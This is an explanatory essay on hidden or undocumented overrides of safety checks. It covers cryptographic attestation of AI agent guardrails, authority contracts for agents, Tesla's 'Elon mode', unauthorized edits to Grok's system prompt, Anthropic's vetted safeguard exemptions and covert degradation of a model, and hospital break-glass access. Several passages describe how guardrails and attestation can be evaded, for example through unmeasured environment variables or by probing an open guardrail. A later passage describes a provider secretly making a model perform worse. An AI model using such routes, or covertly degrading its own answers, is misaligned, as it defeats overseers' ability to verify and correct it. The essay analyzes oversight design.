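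5. The platform signs a document that contains both hashes, using a key that the developer cannot reach.
6. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the published wrapper, and that the second hash matches the message and response she has.

The document contains m = Hash(f), where f is the wrapper, and d = Hash(x, r), where x is the message and r is the response. The user has to infer that the guardrail ran, because neither hash records this directly. She knows from m that f was running, and from f's source code that it applies the guardrail before it releases a response. Her conclusion therefore depends on somebody having read that code correctly.

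She also needs a trustworthy value of m for comparison. According to Sahara AI, she can get it from a program image that the developer releases or from a copy rebuilt from source. If nobody has rebuilt the image from source, she knows that the developer ran the released image, but not that it matches the published code.

Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Nitro has its own override, a debug mode. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave in debug mode produces documents whose measurements are all zeros. Anyone who checks the measurements will therefore notice the override, even if the developer never mentions it.

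### Delay, cost and accuracy

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that used GPT-5.1 as its language model. The wrapper gives the agent only one route to the model, and the guardrail inspects everything on that route. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could ask the agent for a proof in the chat.

To test verification, the researchers changed a line of guardrail code in ten trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This shows that the implementation works, but it is weak evidence about subtler attacks, because any sound use of hashes and signatures would catch such tampering.

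The enclave made guardrail checks and response generation 25% to 38% slower. A check with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, took 0.55 seconds, up from 0.42. A check with Loki, a tool that looks up factual claims on the web, took about 20 seconds, up from 16. Producing a proof added a tenth of a second, and verifying one took five milliseconds. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the average of the two measurements from the Llama Guard test, but the average of all four measurements is about 30%.

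The enclave also needs a larger server, which costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. A company could easily afford the larger server, but a hobbyist might not.

A proof that a guardrail ran is valid even if the guardrail misjudged the response, and the guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content in its test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones.

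Developers could choose a more accurate guardrail. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter in front of a small language model, which reduced the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour while letting all others through. That result covers all possible programs, so it doesn't limit how well a guardrail can handle the requests people usually make.

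### Exemptions and other gaps

Suppose a developer publishes the wrapper's code, including a line that skips the guardrail for certain accounts, and the platform measures all of it. Those accounts then get unchecked responses with valid proofs, because the code ran as written. If the documentation omits the exemption, most users will never learn of it, although anyone could find it by reading the source.

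Attestation still makes reading the published code more useful. Normally, a researcher cannot tell whether the developer runs the same version she inspected. With a matching measurement, she can, so one careful reader can warn everyone else about the exemption.

An override can also sit in settings that the platform does not measure. The security company Trail of Bits found this problem when it audited WhatsApp's system for processing private messages with AI inside enclaves (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The system loaded environment variables after the measurement, so an insider could have used them to change what the program did while the proof stayed valid. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed this before launch by restricting the variables.

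Claude Code's override for deletion prompts is an environment variable. If a wrapper read a similar variable after measurement, a developer could turn off the guardrail without affecting the proof. Jin and colleagues put the guardrail's configuration inside the measured program, which prevents this as long as the wrapper accepts no other settings that affect the check.

The agent is another risk because it runs inside the enclave but the platform does not measure it. If it can execute commands there, it may be able to interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code. *ClawGuard* describes the software as a research prototype. It assumes that nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, which is a demanding assumption for an agent that people use to run tools.

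In the tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. The user has to decide whether to trust that service. She also has to trust AWS to measure programs correctly and protect its signing keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted such keys from Intel and AMD hardware, though not from Amazon's system.

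The Telegram version has a narrower gap, since its proof covers the response but not the user's message. A developer could take an attested "no" from one conversation and present it as the answer to a different question. The general design avoids this by hashing both the message and the response.

A proof also covers only one response, so it cannot show that the developer sent all the others through the enclave. A user who receives no proof will suspect nothing unless she expected one. A proof also would not identify the deletion for someone investigating the deleted directory. The wrapper can check tool calls, but the signed hash covers only the message and the final response.

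### Publishing the guardrail to the developer

Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be open source because a measurement means little if outsiders don't know what the code does. They concede that a dishonest developer can then study the guardrail for weaknesses. In their example, a financial news agent gets misleading advice past the guardrail and attaches a valid proof to it.

The principle of open design gives only weak support here, as with Codex's automatic reviewer. The developer is also an unusually well-placed attacker, because they write the agent's private instructions and can test them as often as needed before any user sees a response.

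Keeping the guardrail private would slow a dishonest developer's search for unsafe content that passes it, but would not prevent it. The proof at least makes that search necessary, since without it the developer could turn the guardrail off. The search may take little effort if the guardrail misses 46% of unsafe content.

An auditor could instead inspect a closed guardrail and publish its measurement. Jin and colleagues doubt this would work for agents that operate across many platforms, because no auditor has everyone's trust. They want users to demand guardrails that researchers have tested publicly and generally consider best practice. Most users would then rely on those researchers' judgement instead of reading the code. A published guardrail is probably still the better choice because outsiders can correct it, but only if developers follow Jin and colleagues' warning not to advertise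 proof that it ran as proof of safety.

### Contracts for an agent's authority

A guardrail that provably ran may still have approved an action based on outdated information or a rule that somebody has since changed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) addresses this with runtime assurance contracts, which specify the evidence an agent needs before it may take a consequential action. The question is whether an agent's authority can change without the change being recorded and independently checked.

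Each contract has a set of mandatory gates. A gate returns 1 if its condition holds, 0 if it fails, and "unknown" if nobody has evaluated it. The agent may act only if the policy has selected "act" as the next step and every applicable gate returns 1:

Permit = [next step = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

The gates check, among other things, whether the action is within bounds, whether the information behind it is current, and whether a qualified reviewer is available in time. If a required reviewer is unavailable, the action waits or stops. Each transition produces a record of the gate results, the reason, the reviewer, and the versions of the rules and context. An approval lapses if any of the reviewed versions changes before the agent acts. A missing record counts as a failure.

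The contract allows a policy to leave out a gate as not applicable only if the policy stores the scope of the exemption and the reason for it. Under such a contract, the colleague who turned off the deletion check would have had to record which deletions were exempt and why.

The contract also bars models from authorising consequential actions. A model's verdict can count as evidence, but something else has to be able to block the action if the model is wrong. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review do not meet this condition for many actions, because a second model's approval is enough for the action to proceed. To comply, their makers would have to write fixed checks for those actions or return the decisions to people. In Anthropic's experiment, however, people approved most of the dangerous commands.

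Among related proposals, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) ties approvals and exceptions to the exact state of the work they concern, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lets only a current activation record extend an agent's authority. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) notes that checking signed evidence against a policy is an established design. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) comes closest to combining contracts with attestation, because its system attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within its authorised job.

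### The failure-injection study

Zabolotnii tested the contract's decision rule in one domain, coding agents that propose to write a file. The corrected version of the study, from October 2026, uses 174 constructed cases, of which 87 contain a fault and 87 are matched harmless cases. Sixty-three of the faults, such as a write outside the permitted folders, require a block. The other 24, such as a change that silences a test, require human review.

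The study applied each decision rule to the same cases. One rule required every gate to pass. Another added up weighted risk signals and refused the action if the total reached a threshold. The third checked only the declared file path and the format of the change. After the first run, Zabolotnii revised the guard to catch seven faults it had missed.

| Decision rule | Missed blocks (of 63) | Missed reviews (of 24) | Harmless cases refused (of 87) |
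|---|---|---|---|
| All gates, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All gates, revised guard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, published example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted score, best settings, revised guard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The example settings, taken from a vendor's documentation, are weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 with a threshold of 0.6. No signal can reach 0.6 alone, so an action with only one fault, even a serious one, goes through. Zabolotnii proves that, for signals that are either on or off, the score always agrees with the gates if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one signal is enough to refuse the action.

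The gates therefore have no advantage over a well-chosen threshold, but they remove a setting that someone could choose badly. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.6 works much like an override, because every detector still runs but none can stop an action alone. A log that records only the total score would not make this obvious.

The revised guard's zeros are weak evidence, because Zabolotnii tested it on the cases that had exposed its gaps. A better test used 124 cases that OpenAI's Codex wrote without seeing the gates. The gates let through 35 of the 79 faults and refused one of the 45 harmless cases. The best-tuned score let through the same 35 faults. Requiring every gate to pass does not help if no gate detects the fault. Zabolotnii attributes two of the 35 misses to the test setup and 17 to faults that the detectors deliberately ignore or were never meant to catch. That leaves 16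 misses among 62 faults, or 26%.

Another test is closer to the problem of unrecorded overrides. Zabolotnii wrote 18 sequences in which rules, information or reviewers could change before the agent acted. The full contract produced the intended result in all 18. A version that checked only the current gates got 12 right, and one that accepted old approvals after the rules or context changed got 13. The version that accepted old approvals could let an agent delete something based on an approval from last week, even if the rules had changed since then.

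In a final simulation of 72 attempts to merge code, the contract matched every label two AI judges had assigned. So did a separately written system that kept the same records and followed the same policy. The benefit seems to come from tracking versions and approvals, which developers could add to existing software without adopting this contract.

All the cases are artificial, and outsiders cannot rerun the main test because Zabolotnii has not released the gates it uses. The study also did not measure how long real reviewers would take or how much harm a delayed action might cause. Both matter most when stopping is itself dangerous, such as when an absent reviewer delays a patient's medication.

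## Undocumented overrides at Tesla and xAI

Attestation can reveal an override only if the maker publishes the guardrail and lets users check the proof. Tesla and xAI had done neither when outsiders learned that someone could bypass one of each company's checks. In 2023, a security researcher publicized a setting that stopped Tesla's cars from checking on the driver. In 2025, users noticed strange answers from xAI's chatbot, Grok, and xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had bypassed internal review.

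### The steering-wheel prompts

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. According to Bloomberg News, Tesla's website describes it as intended for "a fully attentive driver" with their hands on the wheel. To enforce this, the car regularly prompts the driver to apply a slight turning force, or torque, to the steering wheel. Tangermann calls these alerts "nags" in *Tesla in Trouble Over “Elon Mode” That Turns Off Autopilot Safety Features*. A driver who keeps ignoring them can't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

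The prompts are a guardrail because they can stop Autopilot regardless of what its driving software would do next. They are crude, since a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that anyone is watching the road. They also interrupt attentive drivers, so even careful drivers may want to turn them off, much as careful developers want fewer approval prompts. A developer who uses bypass mode mostly risks her own files and her employer's, but a driver without prompts also endangers passengers and other road users, who have no way of knowing that the check is off.

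### How the setting came to light

In June 2023, CNBC reported on an Autopilot setting that let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for an extended time. Bloomberg News credits an online security researcher with naming it "Elon mode", after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Fung, in *Washington investigates Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ autopilot*, describes the name as unofficial. The name is not evidence that Musk used the setting.

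The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in August 2021. In June 2022 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which covered how Tesla monitors drivers and enforces their attention. On 26 July 2023, nearly two years after the investigation began, the agency's acting chief counsel, Donaldson (2023), wrote to Tesla that NHTSA had only "recently" become aware of the setting Tesla had built to turn off one of Autopilot's main checks.

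Tesla had chances to tell the agency about the override, and could have done so in confidence if it wanted to keep it from the public. The company and the agency were in regular contact about automated driving, and CleanTechnica (2023) notes a recall that February involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software.

### What NHTSA ordered Tesla to disclose

Donaldson's letter came with a special order, a legal demand for information that a Tesla officer had to answer under oath. Several of its ten requests covered when Tesla had introduced the software to its engineering cars and to consumer cars, how many of each had it installed, and on how many someone had enabled the setting. The number of installations alone could greatly overstate how many cars were driven without prompts, because the setting could be present but inactive.

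Donaldson also asked how to turn the setting on and off, how long Autopilot would then run without a prompt, and which warnings remained. He asked Tesla to justify installing the software in consumer cars, to explain which cars or owners were eligible, and to disclose any plans to enable it more widely within a year. He also requested Tesla's instructions to its test drivers, its findings from driving with the setting on, and any reports of crashes or near misses.

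Tesla had until 25 August to reply. A late or incomplete answer could cost up to $26,315 a day, to a maximum of $131,564,183. At that rate, a year's delay would have cost about $9.6 million. For a company of Tesla's size, the criminal penalties were probably a stronger incentive, because falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison.

NHTSA made the letter public on 29 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023). Bloomberg News reports that Tesla had answered the agency's questions on time, but confidentially. Neither the order nor the news reports of August 2023 establish how many customers had the setting, how Tesla chose them, or whether any of them crashed while using it.

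NHTSA closed the wider investigation in 2024, after Tesla had recalled cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, and opened another into whether the recall had worked. The recall did not address Donaldson's questions about who is eligible to turn those checks off.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network. Like most chatbots, it works from a system prompt, instructions the company places before each conversation. Editing that prompt changes the chatbot's behaviour immediately for everyone, without retraining. xAI had a review process for such edits, which served as a guardrail on its staff and, through them, on what Grok posts.

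In February 2025, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that xAI engineering lead Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee, who had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change once users began pointing it out.

The second change came three months later. According to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduces, someone modified Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the fault and that Grok returned to normal after a few hours. Grok also cast doubt on the number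 of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which xAI attributed to the same change.

xAI called the edit unauthorised and acknowledged that it had circumvented the review process. It did not say who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out, and heise online adds that it did not explain how that person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI had left some employees a way to write directly to the live prompt, which would be an override path, or whether someone broke into an account or exploited a bug. xAI's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review makes the first explanation more likely.

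xAI could give the time of the edit almost to the minute, 3:15 a.m., which suggests that one of its systems had recorded it. If so, a log entry existed for hours while the public found the problem by reading Grok's replies. Such a record can help assign blame later, but it needs to trigger an alert if the company wants to act before users find the problem.

### Whether xAI's remedies worked

The day after the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change. According to IT-Online, it also promised to add checks to keep employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour team to monitor for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

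xAI kept the promise that outsiders could easily verify, and The Decoder (2025) confirms that the prompts appeared on GitHub. The review rules and the monitoring team are internal, so the public has only the company's word for them.

Publishing the prompts would not by itself have exposed the edit of 14 May. An employee who bypasses review to change the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy, so readers would see the approved text while Grok followed a different one. The published version is reliable only if xAI's servers load the prompt directly from it, or if some form of attestation proves that the two match. Users can still compare Grok's behavior with the published prompt, and if Grok keeps returning to a subject that isn't in it, they have grounds to ask whether someone has changed the live one.

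Tighter review addresses the cause more directly, and would have done so after February too. By then, xAI knew that one employee could change what Grok told millions of people. It removed the instruction but evidently left at least one way for someone to add another.

The remedies did not prevent further failures. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler, and xAI blamed a software update outside the language model. The incident shows that changes outside the system prompt can also alter what a chatbot posts. It doesn't prove that the new review rules failed, because by xAI's account no employee evaded review. The monitoring team looks at answers Grok has already given, so it can shorten such an incident but not prevent it.

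### Defending an undocumented path

Besides letting engineers test a system, an undocumented override can let a company try a change on a few customers before deciding whether to offer it to everyone. If the company announced the trial, unsuitable people would ask to join and others would try to copy it uninvited. Donaldson's letter supports this last point, since he feared that "more drivers may attempt to activate it" now that the public knew of the setting.

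The argument works for Tesla's engineering cars. Tesla may, for example, have been testing whether a camera that watches the driver's eyes could replace the steering-wheel prompts, and its engineers would have had to turn the prompts off to find out. Trained staff can follow a test plan and report what goes wrong. If customers' cars did not contain the setting, their manuals would not need to mention it. MITRE similarly advises chip makers to leave debugging switches out of released products.

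The argument is much weaker for consumer cars. A limited trial could have been safe if Tesla had told the owners what it was testing, collected reports of near misses and informed NHTSA. Tesla could have done all of this while keeping the trial out of the news. Donaldson had to ask about each of these points, so NHTSA, at least, had not received the information that would have made the trial defensible.

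Whether secrecy reduced misuse depends on how a driver turned the setting on, which is why Donaldson asked for the exact steps. If Tesla had to enable it for each car from its own servers, it could have announced the setting and refused unsuitable applicants. If any owner could enable it after learning a sequence of steps, secrecy was the main protection, and it lasted only until one researcher looked closely. In that case, publicity did increase the danger, but Tesla had created it by not restricting who could enable the setting.

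If an override is hidden, a crash investigator who assumes the prompts were working may conclude that the driver ignored repeated warnings when the car gave none. Tesla's safety statistics could also mislead outsiders if they combined data from cars with and without prompts.

The best argument for allowing someone to bypass review of Grok's prompt is speed. If the chatbot begins posting abuse at three in the morning, somebody should be able to change its instructions without waking a reviewer. But xAI did not claim that the 14 May edit was an emergency measure, and an emergency edit does not have to be hidden. The software could accept the edit at once, notify several colleagues, and restore the old prompt unless one of them approves the new one within an hour. That would have limited the May edit without delaying a genuine repair.

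Neither defence requires hiding the path from everyone. Tesla could have withheld the activation steps from the public while telling NHTSA and the participating owners. xAI could have kept its emergency procedure internal, as long as its managers knew who could use it and were told about each use.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic openly exempts some customers from some of its safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

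Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. The classifiers would constantly block a security team that has to examine real malware. The exemption lets that team work without loosening them for everyone else.

Fable's users can tell when the guardrail blocks a request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers the biology requests. Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and describes the safeguards as equally robust.

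Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains who can get the cybersecurity exemption. Since October, the programme has had three tiers, which also apply to recent Opus and Sonnet models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how often the safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 in a test of ten multistage attack challenges, each attempted five times. The table combines both sources, and its last column covers only the access levels for which Help Net Security gives results.

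| Access | Main work permitted | Who may apply | Approved users | Result of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Code review, patching, sorting security alerts | No application needed | No limit | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
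| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | – |

The success rate rose from zero to 68% with no change to the model. No safeguard intervened in the 16 failures under Red Team Access, so they came from the model's limits. Such an exemption is therefore valuable to an attacker, which explains why Anthropic verifies applicants instead of accepting claims typed into a conversation. Another reason, according to its system card, is that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

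An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must show proof of its organisation's security programme, name the programme's leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team also needs evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. Organisations must attest to background checks and controlled devices. If a company exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses the exemption until the number of users is back within the limit.

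Some limits remain in every tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and the cyber exemption leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic also requires customers to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic does not have the same records for all customers with relaxed safeguards.

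### What the public can learn about Mythos access

Anthropic publishes the criteria but no list of the customers who met them, though some names are public. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) identifies three early recipients of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. By June, Project Glasswing, the programme that then controlled access, had about 200 member organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Other customers announce themselves. The security company ArmorCode did so in August when it joined the Cyber Verification Program, according to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026). None of these sources gives the current number of Mythos customers or the number Anthropic refused.

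There is a reasonable case for withholding the full list of approved accounts, because publishing it would tell criminals whose passwords to steal. An approved account works like a key, and the principle of open design allows keys to stay secret as long as the rules are public. Tesla's setting differs because the public did not know the rules either.

But the criteria alone cannot show whether Anthropic applies them fairly. Anthropic warns in its guide that applicants who match the description may still fail, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A foreign hospital that failed to get access then could not have told from the programme's rules whether the reason was inadequate security or its location. Anthropic could publish the number of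 approvals, refusals and withdrawals for each tier, sector and country without naming anyone.

The US government's role is also only partly public. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 remained restricted under a government order, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic now works with the government to review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic's guide does not specify which agency takes part, what that agency looks for or whether it can veto an applicant.

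The published tiers also leave out some of those who benefit from the exemption. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and runs on Mythos. These customers have not passed the programme's checks, but they can use the model only for what the product does. Approved security firms can apply to use Claude on behalf of clients, who receive a finished report and never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's guide does not mention any requirement that the firms tell these clients which safeguards were off.

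Inside an approved organisation, disclosure depends on the plan. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns the exemption to particular roles. On the smaller Team plan, Defense Access turns on automatically for every user. Anthropic's guide doesn't mention any sign in the conversation of which tier applies, so an employee in the accounts department could have the relaxed safeguards without knowing it.

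### Fable 5's invisible restriction

Anthropic was less open with users about another feature of these models, which restricted users rather than exempting anyone. The system card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, described a safeguard against using the model for "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models). According to mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the examples included training pipelines and AI chip design. If a classifier detected such work, Anthropic would make Fable less effective without telling the user. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the possible methods, including altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity.

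The system card documented this safeguard, but few users would have found the passage, and the safeguard acted without notifying them. After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Flagged requests now go visibly to an Opus model, and developers receive a reason for the refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which is the clearest argument for concealment that any of these companies has given. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic reasoned that it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. It then conceded that this was "the wrong tradeoff".

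The claim about false positives is hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check. When a visible block stops a researcher's harmless request, she can complain, and the company learns where its classifier is wrong. If she gets a deliberately poor answer instead, she will probably blame the model or her own question, so an invisible safeguard produces few complaints even if it makes many mistakes.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that companies could use the same techniques to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject or more favourable to one government, without changing how they train it. They could also limit the change to one political party or a single person, which would make it very difficult for anyone else to notice. Grok's case supports this concern, because users caught the May edit when Grok mentioned South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If the editor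 had restricted the instruction to questions about South Africa, or to a few thousand accounts, it might have lasted much longer.

Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions, and that they disclose any other interventions prominently, not deep in a system card. It wants third parties to verify such pledges eventually. Until they can, the pledge would mainly help employees who discover a hidden intervention, because they could report that the company had broken a public commitment.

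## Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have long let clinicians open patient records that the system would normally withhold. Staff know about this override, the system logs each use, and the hospital should check afterwards whether the clinician had a good reason. This makes hospitals a favourable case for testing whether logging every bypass is enough to hold people to account. The evidence from Norway is unusually detailed because researchers there have studied the logs and state auditors have studied what hospitals do with them.

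### From refusal to review

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency department, and the doctor needs a medication list that another ward wrote last year. Most hospital systems base permissions on a person's job and department, and this doctor's permissions do not cover the other ward's patients. Break-glass access then works roughly like this:

1. The system refuses to open the record but offers emergency access.
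2. The doctor states why she needs the record and usually enters her password again.
3. The record opens for a limited time. Some systems open only part of it, so she has to repeat the procedure to see more.
4. The system logs who she is, which record she opened, when and why.
5. Someone at the hospital later reviews the entry.

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* treats a stated reason, an automatic log and a later review as the established core of break-glass access. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) lists requiring a password, opening only part of the record and setting a time limit as common extra safeguards.

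The system does not check whether the reason is true, so a doctor who typed a false one would still get in. The protection depends on the review and on her expecting it. Hospitals accept this because a wrong refusal could kill someone. Hystad explains that most safety-critical systems, such as those in banks and nuclear plants, deny access when in doubt, whereas health care allows it. Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), likewise argues that nobody can predict everything that care will require, and that in a crisis access to information matters more than privacy.

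*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that the system verify evidence of the emergency and give the doctor only the smallest set of records relevant to it. For the unconscious patient, that might include medications and allergies but exclude old psychiatric notes. A false claim of emergency would then expose less, but the software would have to select the relevant records and might leave out something the doctor needs.

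### What US law requires

The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, requires organisations to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (*Technical safeguards*, section 164.312, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). They must also have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in the systems that hold this information, and give each user a unique name or number to trace activity to a person.

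The word "examine" means that storing a log is not enough. But the section doesn't set how often anyone must examine the log, and it doesn't require a stated reason for emergency access, a specific review of emergency entries, or a break-glass function. Its general access rule covers software programs as well as people, so a hospital's AI agent would need access rights too.

US hospitals often use break-glass differently from the emergency in the example. *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?*, a guide from the American Medical Association, describes it as an extra barrier around selected records, such as those of hospital employees who are also patients. Anyone outside the care team has to authenticate again and give a specific reason, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. The association advises hospitals to add the barrier only for employees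 who ask for it, because applying it to all of them takes time from the clinicians who treat them. The association represents doctors, who lose that time, but there is also a security argument for its advice, since reviewers can learn more from each log entry when fewer legitimate users have to break the glass.

### An exception for one opening in six

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. Staff used these so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The researchers also concluded that the hospital could not feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons given for using exceptions were predefined or uninformative.

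Norwegian hospital systems generally have two kinds of exception. Emergency access is for genuine emergencies, while a general exception, called *aktualisering*, covers legitimate work that no one anticipated when setting permissions. Citing Røstad's research at eight hospitals in central Norway, Hystad reports that in one month staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or for 17% of record openings, and emergency access 67 times. He gives the latter as 0.07% of openings, although his other figures imply about 0.02%.

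Only the emergency log is small enough to review entry by entry. At five minutes per entry, it would take less than six hours a month, while the general log would take about 4,500 hours, or full-time work for 30 people. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal practice that somebody must look into. With 67 cases between them, eight hospitals could meet that requirement.

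*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites other Norwegian research in which staff had used self-authorised access on about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so. The share of records is much higher than the 17% but compatible with it, because it counts records rather than openings. If each opening had a 17% chance of being an exception, a record that staff opened four times would have a 53% chance of at least one.

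### Reasons that explain very little

The stated reason should help a reviewer tell proper use from improper use. A project that Hystad cites found that the general exception accounted for about 15% of documents opened at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo. A third of the exception's most frequent users did not deliberately choose among the reasons offered. Of 17 heavy users the project interviewed, about half found the procedure irritating and the rest said one gets used to it.

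The reasons on the menu can be too general to expose misuse. One widely used Norwegian system offers reasons such as "follow-up work" and "teaching", which may be true but would not help a reviewer identify a nurse who opened her neighbour's record out of curiosity.

Norway's national audit office examined access to patient records at four hospital trusts in 2014. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* found that the predefined reasons for opening a record fitted staff's work poorly, and that the systems accepted any word or character as a justification, even a full stop. All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none checked systematically on its own initiative, and the few checks they made were mainly at patients' request. The auditors concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a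 trust discovered snooping.

Some of these logs would have been hard for even a careful reviewer to interpret. At two of the trusts, staff had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so an entry could name the wrong person. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee used the general exception, other staff could open the record through their normal access for 24 hours without giving a reason. The exception log would therefore have shown only one override, even though many people could have viewed the record.

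In a survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted reading patient records at least once without a professional reason. The survey doesn't show whether they used an exception to get access or already had it.

Logging probably deters some improper use, but it also deters some proper use. In the same survey, 5.1% said they had at least once not read information they should have read, because the log would show it. In a separate survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. These are self-reports, and people may be more willing to admit to caution than to reading records out of curiosity. Still, a hospital could harm patients if it made staff more afraid of the log without making its permissions more accurate.

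### How a routine exception hides misuse

When normal permissions are too narrow, staff need emergency access for everyday work. The log then fills with legitimate entries, and an improper one no longer stands out.

Suppose that a hospital records every bypass and that 30 improper look-ups occur in a month. In a log with 67 legitimate entries, they would make up almost a third of the total, and a reviewer would soon find one. In a log with 54,096 legitimate entries, they would make up about one in 1,800, and a reviewer who read 100 entries at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any.

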